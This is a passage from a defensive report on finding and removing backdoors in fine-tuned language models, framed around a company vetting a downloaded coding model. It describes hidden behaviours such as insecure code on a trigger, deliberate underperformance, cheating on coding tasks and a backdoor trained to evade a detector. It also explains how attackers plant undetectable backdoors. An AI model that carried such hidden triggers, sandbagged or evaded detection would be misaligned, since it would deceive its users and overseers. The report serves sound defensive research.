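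The need for labelled models is a serious obstacle for Larkfield. Another TrojAI detector, which worked directly on individual weights, was trained on 120 to 288 models per round. Even 120 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model would take up about 17 TB, and someone would have to fine-tune each one.

Comparing weights is also difficult because reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change any of the model's answers. Two models trained from different random weights may therefore do the same thing with their neurons in a different order, which makes a weight-by-weight comparison meaningless. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one set of image classifiers trained from scratch. On a set of models that already lined up, sorting lowered it from 1.0 to 0.80 because it discarded information about position. Larkfield's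 model should line up with the original because the group made it by fine-tuning the original.

As models grew, TrojAI's teams had more success with trigger inversion than with weight statistics. This is consistent with the poor results of trigger inversion described earlier, because TrojAI's detectors only had to decide whether a model had a backdoor, which doesn't require finding the exact trigger.

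### Subtracting the original model

With a reference model, the engineer can look only at what changed. For each block of weights, a program computes

Δ = W_suspect − W_original.

Subtracting a reference model first improved detection in three of six TrojAI rounds and made little or no difference in the other three. For the detector that worked on individual weights, it raised ROC-AUC from 0.90 to 0.97 on question-answering models and from 0.90 to 0.96 in one round of object detection. In another object-detection round, that detector stayed close to chance with or without the subtraction. The test team trained models from scratch where it could, partly because detection became much easier when all the models in a set came from one source.

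These detectors still learned from labelled models, but Larkfield can also use the difference directly. For each neuron, the engineer could divide the size of the change by the size of the original weights. If fine-tuning changed most neurons by about 1 percent but eight by 60 percent, those eight would be worth inspecting, since someone may have edited them by hand. This would be a reasonable first test for the kind of edit Microsoft described, which changed fewer than ten neurons.

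A backdoor learned from poisoned examples is harder to see this way. The group trained the model on 50,000 programming requests. If some were poisoned, the same training run taught the model both the legitimate and the hidden behaviour, and the difference in weights doesn't show which changes belong to which. Subtracting the original weights also can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original model, because it cancels out.

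### Building a substitute reference model

The engineer could instead compare the internal activity of the two models on the same prompts. Fine-tuning changes this activity almost everywhere, however, so the effect of a backdoor could disappear among ordinary differences. Activation-matched fine-tuning, which Haselhorst and colleagues introduced in September 2026, removes most of the ordinary differences first:

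1. The defender chooses a clean model to start from, preferably the one the suspect derives from.
2. A program runs the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and records its activity in every layer at the last token.
3. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the clean model until its activity on those prompts is close to the suspect's.
4. Both models process a wider range of test prompts, and a program ranks the prompts by how much the activity still differs.
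5. The defender reads the highest-ranked prompts and looks for a common theme.

The training in step 3 minimises the average over prompts x of

Σ_l |r_l(x) − s_l(x)|²,

where r_l and s_l are the activity of the substitute and the suspect in layer l. The main score in step 4 is

Σ_l (1 − cos(r_l(x), s_l(x))),

which is 0 when the two models' activity points in the same direction in every layer. Ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the substitute learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden rule. The two should then differ most on prompts related to that rule.

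A defender can learn about a trigger from prompts that only partly match it. In the model that quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans, prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group of prompts, and prompts that expressed an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above. Neither kind of prompt activates the backdoor, but together they give the defender a good idea of the trigger.

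Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 models with 518 groups of ten prompts. The table gives a ranking score (nDCG) that equals 1 when the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first.

| Hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Slants policy answers for federal employees | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Writes a fixed phrase after an arbitrary string | 0.40 | 0.17 |
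| Answers harmful requests after a memorised ending (two models) | 0.80 and 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Deliberately does badly on multiple-choice tests | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheats on coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Avoids subjects sensitive in China: Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Avoids subjects sensitive in China: DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 |

These results are promising, but some scores overstate how well the method works. An AI model wrote the test prompts without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers asked it to include a few groups close to the triggers. The perfect score for cheating depends on a single relevant group, and Haselhorst and colleagues advise readers to give it less weight. In the two models with a memorised ending, the method pointed to harmful requests, which reveals the behaviour but not the ending that activates it. Because that ending is an arbitrary string of characters, a defender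 can't get closer to it by testing related topics.

The method only ranks prompts, so some will come first even if the model is clean, and someone has to judge whether they point to a backdoor. In one experiment, the researchers trained the Harry Potter model to evade the method. Its backdoor then responded to at most 48 percent of its triggers instead of all of them. This suggests that evading the method makes a backdoor less reliable, but the researchers tested only one backdoor.

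All 12 models had roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. To use the method on its own model, Larkfield would need more than 14 chips with 80 GB each, because fully fine-tuning it takes about 1.1 TB of memory. One pass through 10,000 prompts of 200 tokens each would take less than two chip-hours at the speed assumed earlier. The engineer could use the threat list to write groups of test prompts about the payment library, passwords and cloud providers, and add prompts on unrelated programming topics for comparison.

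TrojAI's teams had success with a related idea when they had few labelled models. They trained "student" models to imitate the suspect model and looked for statistical discrepancies, which were larger when the suspect model had a backdoor.

### Inspecting adapters

If the group had published an adapter instead of a complete model, the changes would already be in a separate file. A LoRA adapter leaves a block of original weights W in place and adds the product of two much smaller blocks:

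W′ = W + BA.

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. At rank 16, a common setting, B and A together contain about 262,000, or 0.4 percent as many. The change has at most 16 independent directions, so an analyst can examine each one and see how the model behaves without it. The engineer can also run every test with and without the adapter, using the base model as an exact reference.

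Some publishers merge the adapter into the weights before they release the model. Subtracting the original weights from the released ones recovers the change, apart from small rounding errors. This lets Larkfield check part of the group's account. If the group said it had used a rank-16 adapter, but the difference had hundreds of strong directions, the group must have changed the model in some other way too.

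Even a small LoRA file can carry a backdoor, and TrojAI's test team planted some of its backdoors this way. *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026), from the security company CrowdStrike, presents a two-stage approach to detecting such models before deployment.

Adapters could also make weight statistics more practical for large models. A research group could train hundreds of clean and altered adapters, each perhaps 1 GB or less, for one popular base model and share them as examples for detectors. Buyers would still have to check the base model separately.

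### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. TrojAI's test team used one of the simplest kinds. It collected the activity at the last token of many prompts, then computed the average for prompts that activated the backdoor, μ_active, and for all the others, μ_other. The score for a new prompt with activity h is

(μ_active − μ_other) · h.

A high score means that the activity resembles that of prompts that activate the backdoor.

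The team tested such probes on 40 language models with known triggers, some with several backdoors each. It trained a probe after every layer and recorded the best ROC-AUC for each backdoor. ROC-AUC here measures how well a probe distinguishes between prompts, not between models. The mean was 0.935 and the median 0.993, both slightly too high because the team chose the best layer from the test results. To check that the probes weren't just recognising the trigger's last word, the team put that word alone into some harmless prompts, which made almost no difference to the best results. In most models, the probes reached nearly full accuracy by about the fourth layer.

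The results depended on where the team put the planted response in the training examples. The mean was 0.998 when the response came immediately after the trigger, but fell to 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. This is likely because a model about to give its planted response must already represent it at the end of the trigger, where the probe reads the activity.

These probes were trained on examples containing the trigger, which a defender searching for an unknown backdoor would not have. The experiment therefore shows that a model clearly represents when its backdoor is active, but not that someone could have found the backdoor this way. If Larkfield discovered a trigger another way, a probe could help the engineer find variations of it or watch for it while the model is in use.

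Some probes can be trained on less specific examples. Haselhorst and colleagues cite a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which probes trained on generic pairs of contrasting texts could predict when certain backdoored models would misbehave. But such a probe can raise an alarm only when the model processes an input that contains the trigger, so it is better suited to monitoring the assistant in use than to ruling out a backdoor beforehand.

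Another TrojAI experiment measured attention in altered Gemma 2 and Llama 2 models and found that the trigger word received an unusually large share. Microsoft's scanner, by contrast, treats a candidate as suspicious if it receives little attention from the rest of the prompt. These findings may be compatible, since the two measures differ and the TrojAI comparison used only five prompts per trigger. But a defender shouldn't assume that every trigger attracts attention in the same way.

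### Sparse autoencoders

Probes look for something specified in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that instead tries to break a model's activity into recognisable parts. It learns to rebuild the activity x in a layer as

x ≈ b + Σ_j h_j d_j,

where each d_j is a direction called a feature, h_j measures how active it is, and b is a constant. Only a few features may be active at a time. This restriction is useful because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, while a feature may correspond to one, such as words about music. An analyst might hope to find a feature for a planted trigger as well.

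Reese and colleagues report one attempt to isolate a backdoor with autoencoders, which was inconclusive. The team compared two small question-answering models, one clean and one altered to answer "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text. It trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features for each of the 12 layers. If the autoencoders had isolated the backdoor, text containing "playfully" should have activated noticeably different features in the altered model. The features did differ in several layers, but they also differed for harmless text, so the team couldn't attribute the difference to the backdoor. A test of only two models is too small to rule out the technique.

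Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, had more success with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. Certain phrases made these models continue English text in French or German, a harmless behaviour that software can measure easily. The researchers knew the trigger phrases and looked for features that activated on them but not on ordinary text or translation requests. Some features detected the trigger almost perfectly.

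They then tested whether those features controlled the behaviour by switching them off when the trigger was present and activating them when it was absent. In one layer of the larger model, the best French and German features each had an F1 score of 0.946 for recognising their triggers. But activating a French feature made the model continue up to 95 percent of ordinary English prompts in French, while activating a German feature made it continue at most 7 percent in German. The models had seen little German in training, which may explain part of the gap.

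Features from a layer's attention and feed-forward components often activated on the trigger without controlling the model's response. The features that did control it were in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. An engineer who switched off a feature because it activated on the trigger could leave the backdoor working. This matters less for detection, because a feature that activates on the trigger is evidence of a backdoor even if it doesn't control the response. The harder problem is finding such a feature among thousands without knowing the trigger.

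### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better tools may catch more backdoors, but there is a mathematical limit to what they can achieve. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The bank tests the model and finds nothing wrong, but the company has secretly kept a key that lets it get any rejected application approved by changing a few digits.

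They call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. For every efficient test T, the difference

|P(T flags an altered model) − P(T flags a clean model)|

has to be negligibly small, so that the test does no better than guessing. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such backdoors exist, assuming that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe.

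| What the defender can do | Models covered by the proof | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Only send inputs | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Read the weights and training data | Models based on random Fourier features | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Read the weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of a common type (ReLU) | The planted clique problem is hard |

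The proof for defenders who can only send inputs to a model covers more models than the other proofs. The altered classifier behaves differently only on inputs that carry a valid digital signature. Nobody can produce a signature without the secret key, so a tester who lacks the key cannot find even one such input.

The proofs for defenders with full access are more surprising but cover much simpler models. A model based on random Fourier features transforms its input with many randomly chosen waves and learns only how to combine the results. The dishonest trainer uses the correct data and follows the normal procedure, but tampers with the random numbers. Detecting this would require solving a lattice problem, which involves finding short distances in a high-dimensional grid of points. For the neural network with one hidden layer, it would require finding a group of points, all connected to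 one another, hidden in a random graph.

Several cryptographic discoveries in autumn 2026 raise the question of whether these assumptions still hold. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems with a special algebraic structure. But CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, reports no improved attack on unstructured lattices, even with a quantum computer, and no improved attack on mainstream lattice cryptography with an ordinary computer. The proof for random Fourier features relies on lattice problems without that structure, so the discovery doesn't undermine it.

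On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies haven't published the details, but they say the US government's post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. The proof about digital signatures doesn't depend on any particular scheme, so it holds as long as at least one scheme is secure. Neither announcement concerns the planted clique problem.

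### Why real backdoors can still be detectable

Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a skilled attacker can build undetectable backdoors in certain models, but not that every backdoor is undetectable. The detectors described above found many backdoors. The proofs for defenders who can read the weights don't cover Larkfield's model, which is a transformer (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) with dozens of layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether other popular training methods allow the same kind of backdoor, and they think backdoors planted by poisoning data would probably be detectable.

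*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more specific reason to think that poisoned data can't provide this kind of secrecy. To plant a backdoor with poisoned examples, an attacker labels some inputs as triggers and others as ordinary, and the model learns the rule that separates them. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule were too hard to learn from examples, the attacker couldn't have planted it this way either.

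Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The backdoor and the defender's reconstruction became accurate together when a secret rule was easy enough to learn, and neither did better than guessing when the rule was cryptographically hard.

Kaneko's proof is of limited practical help to defenders. It concerns reconstructing the rule behind a trigger, which is a different task from noticing that a backdoor exists. The defender also needs labelled examples of the trigger, which Larkfield doesn't have. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who writes a secret directly into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues did in a language model in 2024.

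The group that made Larkfield's model had full control of the weights, so the company can't rule out a backdoor of that kind. But Larkfield has the model that the group started from, while the bank in the example can compare its model only with what honest training might have produced. To hide a backdoor from Larkfield, an attacker would have to make every change look like the result of ordinary fine-tuning. Nobody has proved whether that is possible for a large language model.

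## Judging an alarm and deciding what to do with the model

Suppose one of these tests flags Larkfield's model. The test may have found a backdoor or reacted to something harmless, so whoever is responsible for the check needs a rough idea of how likely the alarm is to be right before acting on it.

### How often an alarm is right

If 1 in 1,000 models is altered, a set of 10,000 would contain 10 altered models. A detector that catches 90 percent of altered models but also flags 5 percent of clean ones would catch 9 of those 10 and flag about 500 of the 9,990 clean models. Only 9 of its roughly 509 alarms would be correct, so a flagged model would have about a 1.8 percent chance of being altered.

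In general, if p is the share of models that are altered, s the share of altered models that the detector catches, and f its false positive rate, then

P(altered | flagged) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Alarms | Correct alarms | Chance that a flagged model is altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 509 | 9 | 1.8% |
| Detector catches every altered model | 510 | 10 | 2.0% |
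| Detector flags 0.5% of clean models | 59 | 9 | 15% |
| Detector flags 0.05% of clean models | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| 1 in 100 models is altered | 585 | 90 | 15% |
| 1 in 10 models is altered | 1,350 | 900 | 67% |

A perfect catch rate would barely raise the chance that an alarm is correct, because it adds only one correct alarm. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth raises that chance about as much as a tenfold rise in the share of altered models. Researchers can measure the false positive rate if they have enough clean models. Nobody knows the share of altered models, even to within a factor of ten, so it is the biggest source of uncertainty. Larkfield's model is probably at higher risk than the average download because its publisher is unknown and its data is undisclosed, but no figures show how much higher.

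The same calculation is simpler with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds that a model is altered by s/f, which is 18 in this example, so odds of 1 to 999 become 18 to 999. Real detectors can be weaker. In *Lazare, veni foras*, the Microsoft research on backdoors of fewer than ten neurons, Zeng, Severi and colleagues also had AI agents build detectors for such edits. Without a reference model, these detectors flagged 91.4 percent of the edited test models and 9.7 percent of the clean ones. Their alarms multiply the odds by about 9, so if 1 in 1,000 models had such an edit, a flagged model would have less than a 1 percent chance of having one.

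The catch rate matters more when the detector finds nothing, as in the earlier calculation about undiscovered tampering. In this example, a pass lowers the risk of tampering from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. If the detector caught only half of the altered models, a pass would lower the risk to only about 1 in 1,900.

### A scanner that could not clear any model

In November 2026 Tanveer, who works at Microsoft, published results for a scanner that labels each model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean". It inserts rare and special tokens into ordinary chat prompts and searches the answers for requests to run a program, download something or open a file. The scanner labels a model "backdoored" if it finds a clear request of this kind, and "suspicious" if it finds only weaker signs, such as unusual internal activity.

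| | Labelled backdoored | Labelled suspicious | Labelled clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 altered models | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean models | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The strongest label came with evidence a buyer could check. In one altered model, for example, a particular token produced a request to open the Windows program Notepad. The scans took between 7 seconds and two and a half minutes.

The scanner cleared none of the 22 models. Rare tokens cause unusual internal activity in clean models too, so it labelled every clean model "suspicious". In this set, a model with that label was somewhat more likely to be clean than one picked at random, because only one of the five altered models received it. A company that investigated every model the scanner didn't clear would save no work by scanning.

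None of the 17 clean models is in the "backdoored" column, which is encouraging but doesn't establish a low false positive rate. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms is (1 − f)^17. That chance is still 5 percent when f is 16 percent, so at 95 percent confidence the true rate could be as high as about 16 percent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, a researcher would need about 300 clean models with no false alarms. Catching four of five altered models is likewise compatible with a true catch rate of only 34 percent.

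Even these ranges are probably too favourable. Tanveer refined the scanner's rule on the same models after earlier versions raised false alarms, for example over a harmless tutorial on encoding text. Some of the altered models were also related to one another, so they provide less evidence than five separate tests would. Tanveer therefore presents the scanner as a way to choose models for closer inspection and says it can't certify a model as safe.

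### Weaknesses that nobody planted

A detector can correctly find a hidden weakness in a model that nobody has sabotaged. Reese and colleagues report that models often develop natural trojans by learning a false shortcut from their training data. An image classifier that has always seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow. An attacker who discovers the shortcut can exploit it as they would a planted trigger.

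A coding assistant could acquire one in a similar way. If programmers who post "quick" examples online often leave out the security checks, a model trained on their posts might write insecure code whenever a request contains the word "quick". To Larkfield's engineer, this behaviour would look much like the payment-library backdoor on the company's threat list.

Accidental flaws can also arise in the way software runs a model. Hosts often process several users' requests together in a batch to save time. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* describes an analysis that checks whether one user's request can affect another's result. The analysis found more than 200 models on Hugging Face that leaked information between users. The leaks were an unintended effect of dynamic quantization, a method that compresses numbers while the model runs. An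 engineer who found such a leak in a downloaded model could easily suspect an attack.

The cause of a weakness often matters little when Larkfield is deciding whether to use a model. Insecure code is equally dangerous whether someone planted the rule behind it or the model picked it up by accident, and Reese and colleagues note that some backdoor detectors can help find and fix such safety flaws. The cause matters more for what Larkfield does next. A planted backdoor would mean somebody intended harm and may have planted others, so Larkfield should warn other users. A natural trojan gives no reason to distrust the group.

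Natural trojans also make detectors harder to evaluate. When a detector finds a real but accidental weakness in a clean model, researchers count it as a false positive. Some published false positives may therefore be flaws that a buyer would want to know about.

### Why published results may not carry over

A detector overfits when it learns accidental features of the models its developers used. Suppose a laboratory trained its altered models for three passes over the data and its clean models for two. A detector could separate them perfectly by measuring how far the weights had moved, without learning anything about backdoors. It would then flag any thoroughly fine-tuned model.

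TrojAI, which scored detectors on hidden models, analyzed this problem separately in its final report. Reese and colleagues also found that a technique that works well on one type of AI model, such as image recognition, often fails on another, such as language processing. The general idea behind a detector might carry over, but the research teams had to do significant work to adapt it. Larkfield should therefore give little weight to a detection rate measured on other kinds of model.

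In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) examined how researchers test backdoor defences by reading 183 papers published since 2018 and repeating experiments. Researchers had tested more than 73 percent of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images that are easy to classify. Only about 20 percent of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a harder collection with a thousand categories. Researchers almost never tested a defence against an attacker who knew about it, and they rarely reported its computing time or memory use.

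Abad and colleagues tested 15 defences against five attacks in more than 3,000 experiments, using three image collections and four network designs. The defences' effectiveness varied substantially with the set-up. Some that had looked highly effective in published results did much worse on harder images or against stealthier attacks. All of these experiments used image models, so they provide no direct evidence about detectors for language models. But the habits the researchers criticise are not specific to images. One is that papers report too little about what a defence does when there is no backdoor, which is what a buyer most needs to know to judge an alarm.

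*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 benchmark for language models, compares search techniques on several kinds of attack, including a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. A buyer may therefore get an alarm without learning what set it off.

### Turning an alarm into evidence

Larkfield can measure the detector's false positive rate on models like its own by scanning 20 other fine-tuned versions of the same original, each from a different publisher. The hub probably has dozens. If the detector flags 12 of the 20, its alarm about Larkfield's model means very little. If it flags none, the alarm deserves more attention, although the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 14 percent. If 1 in 1,000 models has been altered, the chance that the 20 include an altered one is only about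 2 percent.

A reproducible trigger is much better evidence than any score, but a search tries so many candidates that some can look like triggers by luck. Suppose the model writes insecure code in 8 percent of its answers even without a trigger, and the engineer tries each of 128,000 tokens on ten prompts. About 740 harmless tokens would produce four or more insecure answers by chance. The engineer should therefore retest the best candidates on a hundred or more new prompts, where a harmless token would almost never produce insecure answers at such a high rate.

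The next step is to run the same prompts on the original model, with and without the candidate phrase. The table shows a hypothetical result that would justify serious suspicion.

| Share of answers with insecure code | Without the phrase | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's model | 8% | 61% |
| The original model | 8% | 9% |

If the phrase had the same effect on the original model, the weakness would come from that model, and Larkfield would have no reason to blame the group. The engineer should also try some random phrases of the same length. If the model wrote insecure code in response to many of them, it would be unreliable in general, and the candidate phrase might have no special effect.

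Although a trigger's position usually matters little, the engineer should try a candidate trigger in more than one place. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that one backdoor in a Llama 2 model worked on 66 percent of harmful requests when the trigger was at the beginning, but only 18 percent when it was at the end.

Even a confirmed trigger doesn't prove intent. A model could plausibly learn by accident to write insecure code when a prompt contains the word "quick". But it would be hard to think of an innocent explanation if a meaningless string of characters made the model download a script from a particular address.

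Comparing the weights with those of the original gives weaker evidence. *Watch the Weights* (2025) makes a good case for this comparison when the training data is secret, because even varied substitute data may not contain the inputs that trigger an unknown backdoor. But ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights too. Tanveer tested three versions of the same Llama model, one edited directly, one trained on poisoned examples and one given harmless fine-tuning, and the comparison flagged all three. The outlier score, which is how many standard deviations the most unusual change was above the average, was 20.4 for the edited model, 14.6 for the poisoned one and 14.1 for the harmless one.

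Comparing a fine-tuned model's neurons with those of its base model is more useful for deciding what to test than for judging the model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base model, and reports that this helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. An engineer could use the neurons that changed most to choose topics for test prompts, then judge the model by its answers.

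A second detector can help a lot if its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose both detectors catch 90 percent of altered models and flag 5 percent of clean ones. Of the 10,000 models in the earlier example, both would flag about 8 altered models and 25 clean ones. The chance that a model flagged by both is altered would be about 24 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for a model flagged by one detector alone. If the second detector instead flagged half of the first one's false alarms, the chance would be only 3 percent. Two programs that react to unusual changes in the weights are likely to make many of the same mistakes. A weight comparison and a test of the model's answers are likely to share fewer.

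Tanveer's three Llama models also show why a negative result from one method doesn't rule out tampering that another method has flagged. When the poisoned model generated text freely, its planted phrase appeared in 31 of 39 outputs. The edited model produced neither its trigger nor its planted output in 39 attempts, although the weight comparison had flagged it most strongly.

### Discarding or restricting the model

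Larkfield doesn't have to be convinced that a model is altered before it gives the model up. Let q be the probability that the model is altered, H the cost of the resulting harm and R the cost of switching to another model. On average, switching is cheaper when

qH > R.

If q is 1.8 percent and a stolen customer database would cost Larkfield $2 million, the expected loss is $36,000. If switching to another model costs $15,000, the company is better off discarding this one, even though it is probably clean. The dollar figures are invented, but they illustrate why a buyer with good alternatives can act on weak evidence.

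A hub can't use the same rule, because deleting every flagged model in the first example would remove the work of about 500 innocent publishers to get rid of 9 altered models. Publicly accusing a publisher also needs much stronger evidence, such as a trigger that other people can reproduce. Larkfield should therefore keep a copy of the files, their hashes and the prompts that raised the alarm. It can send these to the hub and to the original model's developer, who may be able to investigate further.

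Larkfield can go back to the original model and either do without the group's changes or fine-tune the original on code it trusts. But a developer that finds a backdoor in its own large model can rarely afford to start again, so repair is important, as *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* argues.

If the company keeps a model while it investigates, it can add a filter that rejects prompts containing a known trigger or rewords every prompt before the model reads it. Rejecting one exact phrase isn't enough, since other words can often set off the same backdoor. The company can also limit what the assistant may do, for example by withholding passwords and requiring approval for commands. This is ordinary security practice and helps whether or not the alarm was right.

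### What removal methods can do

TrojAI began studying repair in 2022, during its second phase. Its final report concludes that how to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model is still unsolved. The methods its teams tried could reduce the threat, but a defender could not be certain that nothing remained of the backdoor.

Several results from 2026 are better than that conclusion might suggest. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* presents DeCNIP, a method that looks for tokens that make the model process harmful requests much as it processes harmless ones. It then disables the neurons most involved in this effect. On six open-weight models, DeCNIP lowered the attack success rate by more than 95 percent relative to its starting value, so a backdoor that worked 60 percent of the time would work less than 3 percent of the time.

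DeCNIP changed only 0.1 percent of the neurons, and the models kept 97 percent of their normal performance on average, including on a programming test. The cruder pruning in ToxScreen did far more damage. But DeCNIP's search relies on the contrast between harmful and harmless requests. A backdoor that adds insecure code to a normal programming answer doesn't provide that contrast, so Larkfield would have to adapt the method and test it again.

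Other methods repair adapters. *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026) describes a method that finds the directions through which a backdoor acts and removes them. It cut the attack success rate from nearly 100 percent to below 10 percent without retraining. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead realigns an adapter's directions layer by layer. In tests on five attacks and three models, each patch took less than 20 seconds to create.

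Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, explain why such repairs can work even when the defender doesn't know the trigger. In the product BA that a LoRA adapter adds to the weights, A reads the input and B writes the result. The defender runs some prompts with and without a harmless ending, such as "thank you", and records how the adapter's output changes. Let u be the main direction of that change, with length 1. The repair removes this direction from B:

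B′ = B − u(uᵀB).

In the adapters tested, one direction in B was so dominant that polite endings activated it as well as the real trigger did. Removing that direction from every adapted part of the model took no more than five seconds and lowered the attack success rate from 60.4 percent to zero. The method worked on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, but removing one direction wasn't enough in a 4-billion-parameter model of a different design.

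Fu and Gao then retrained the repaired models on five poisoned examples. The table gives the attack success rate after one and two passes over those examples.

| Starting point | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored adapter repaired with most existing methods | 92–100% | 100% |
| Backdoored adapter repaired with Fu and Gao's improved method | 0–1% | 25–43% |
| Clean base model without the adapter | 0% | 100% |

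The existing methods in the first row include LoRA-Patch and the one Antipov describes. After these repairs, the models relearned the backdoor in one pass, while a clean model needed two, so part of the backdoor must have survived. This can happen with the repair in the formula above because it changes B but not A. The adapter can still detect the trigger and has to relearn only how to respond to it. Fu and Gao's improved method removes directions from both A and B and adds directions from a harmless adapter, which make the backdoor harder to relearn. They tested it only on models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

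How much this matters depends on whether Larkfield trains the model again. If it doesn't, a suppressed backdoor may stay suppressed. If it fine-tunes the model on code that outsiders can edit, a few bad examples could bring the backdoor back. But the clean model was also fully backdoored after the second pass, so Larkfield would have to guard that data even if it started with a clean model. Fu and Gao retrained with poisoned examples, so their results don't show whether harmless fine-tuning could revive a backdoor.

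Knowledge that a model seems to have forgotten can survive in a similar way. Shone and Dunlap examined models that had been trained to forget dangerous information about cyberattacks, a process called unlearning. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, through mechanisms that resembled backdoors.

Steering is a different approach that leaves the weights alone. While the model runs, software adds a fixed direction d to its internal activity h in one layer:

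h′ = h + cd,

where c sets the strength and sign of the push. In November 2026 Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. One direction came from six general questions that Anthropic had used to build probes for backdoored models. It worked no better than random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor throughout a model family without breaking the models. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but a defender who knows the trigger has already solved much of the problem.

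Anthropic's probes detected some backdoors, so a direction that reveals a backdoor doesn't necessarily control it. Some of the features that Antoun and colleagues studied were similar.

Two other methods that Antipov describes don't require knowing the trigger. One is for people who fine-tune a model on data they don't fully trust. They add several small blocks to the model and train it so that any backdoor collects in one of them, which they then switch off. In most tests on four model families, the attack success rate fell from nearly 100 percent to between 0 and 10 percent. Larkfield could use this method if it fine-tuned the original model itself, but not to repair the finished model.

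The other repair is closer to Larkfield's situation because it needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy. Defenders make several copies of the suspect model and teach each one a different test backdoor. If the test backdoors rely on the same parts of the network, the unknown backdoor may rely on them too. Defenders suppress those parts, then briefly fine-tune the model to restore its normal performance. The repair removed various backdoors in experiments, but it could miss one that works differently from the test backdoors.

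### Testing a repair without the trigger

An engineer who doesn't have the trigger can't compute the attack success rate, the obvious measure of a repair. Rerunning the detector that raised the alarm is a poor test on its own, because the repair may remove the sign it detects and leave the backdoor working. A more informative test is to rerun another method that also flagged the model before the repair but uses different evidence.

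Larkfield can also test the repair method on backdoors it plants itself. The engineer would give several copies of the suspect model a harmless rule with a known trigger, such as mentioning pelicans after a certain word. Someone who doesn't know the triggers would repair the copies, and the engineer would measure how often each rule still works. Even if all 20 of 20 test backdoors disappeared, the method's true failure rate on backdoors like these could still be up to 14 percent at 95 percent confidence. The test backdoors should include phrases, topics and situations, since a repair that removes single-word triggers may not remove the others. These tests don't directly show whether the repair removed the unknown backdoor, which may be of a kind the engineer didn't try.

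The engineer can also use the copies to run Fu and Gao's retraining test, which retrains a repaired copy and the clean original on the same few examples of a test backdoor. If the repaired copy learns the backdoor much faster than the original does, the repair has probably only suppressed it. Repairing the clean original in the same way also helps, because any quality it loses must come from the repair.

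To measure that loss, Larkfield should have the repaired model write complete programs, then run them and scan them for security flaws. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so a coding assistant could keep its score on a programming quiz and still write worse programs. If the repair changed the weights, the owner also has to approve the result as a new model, with new hashes and new checks, before anyone installs it.

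## Independent auditors, shared test models and public rules

Larkfield can run most of the tests described so far by itself, but there are some obstacles it can't remove alone. The model's developer decides who sees the training records, and one small user has little power to make the developer share them.

Test models are also expensive for a single buyer. To show that a detector flags fewer than 1 percent of clean models, the engineer would need about 300 clean versions of the base model, and perhaps 300 altered ones to measure the catch rate. Suppose the engineer fine-tunes each version on 25 million tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so at the speed and price assumed earlier, each version would take about 15 chip-hours and cost $44. The set would cost about $26,000 before staff time, more than the $15,000 Larkfield would pay to switch models in the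 earlier example. If 100 buyers split the cost, each would pay about $260.

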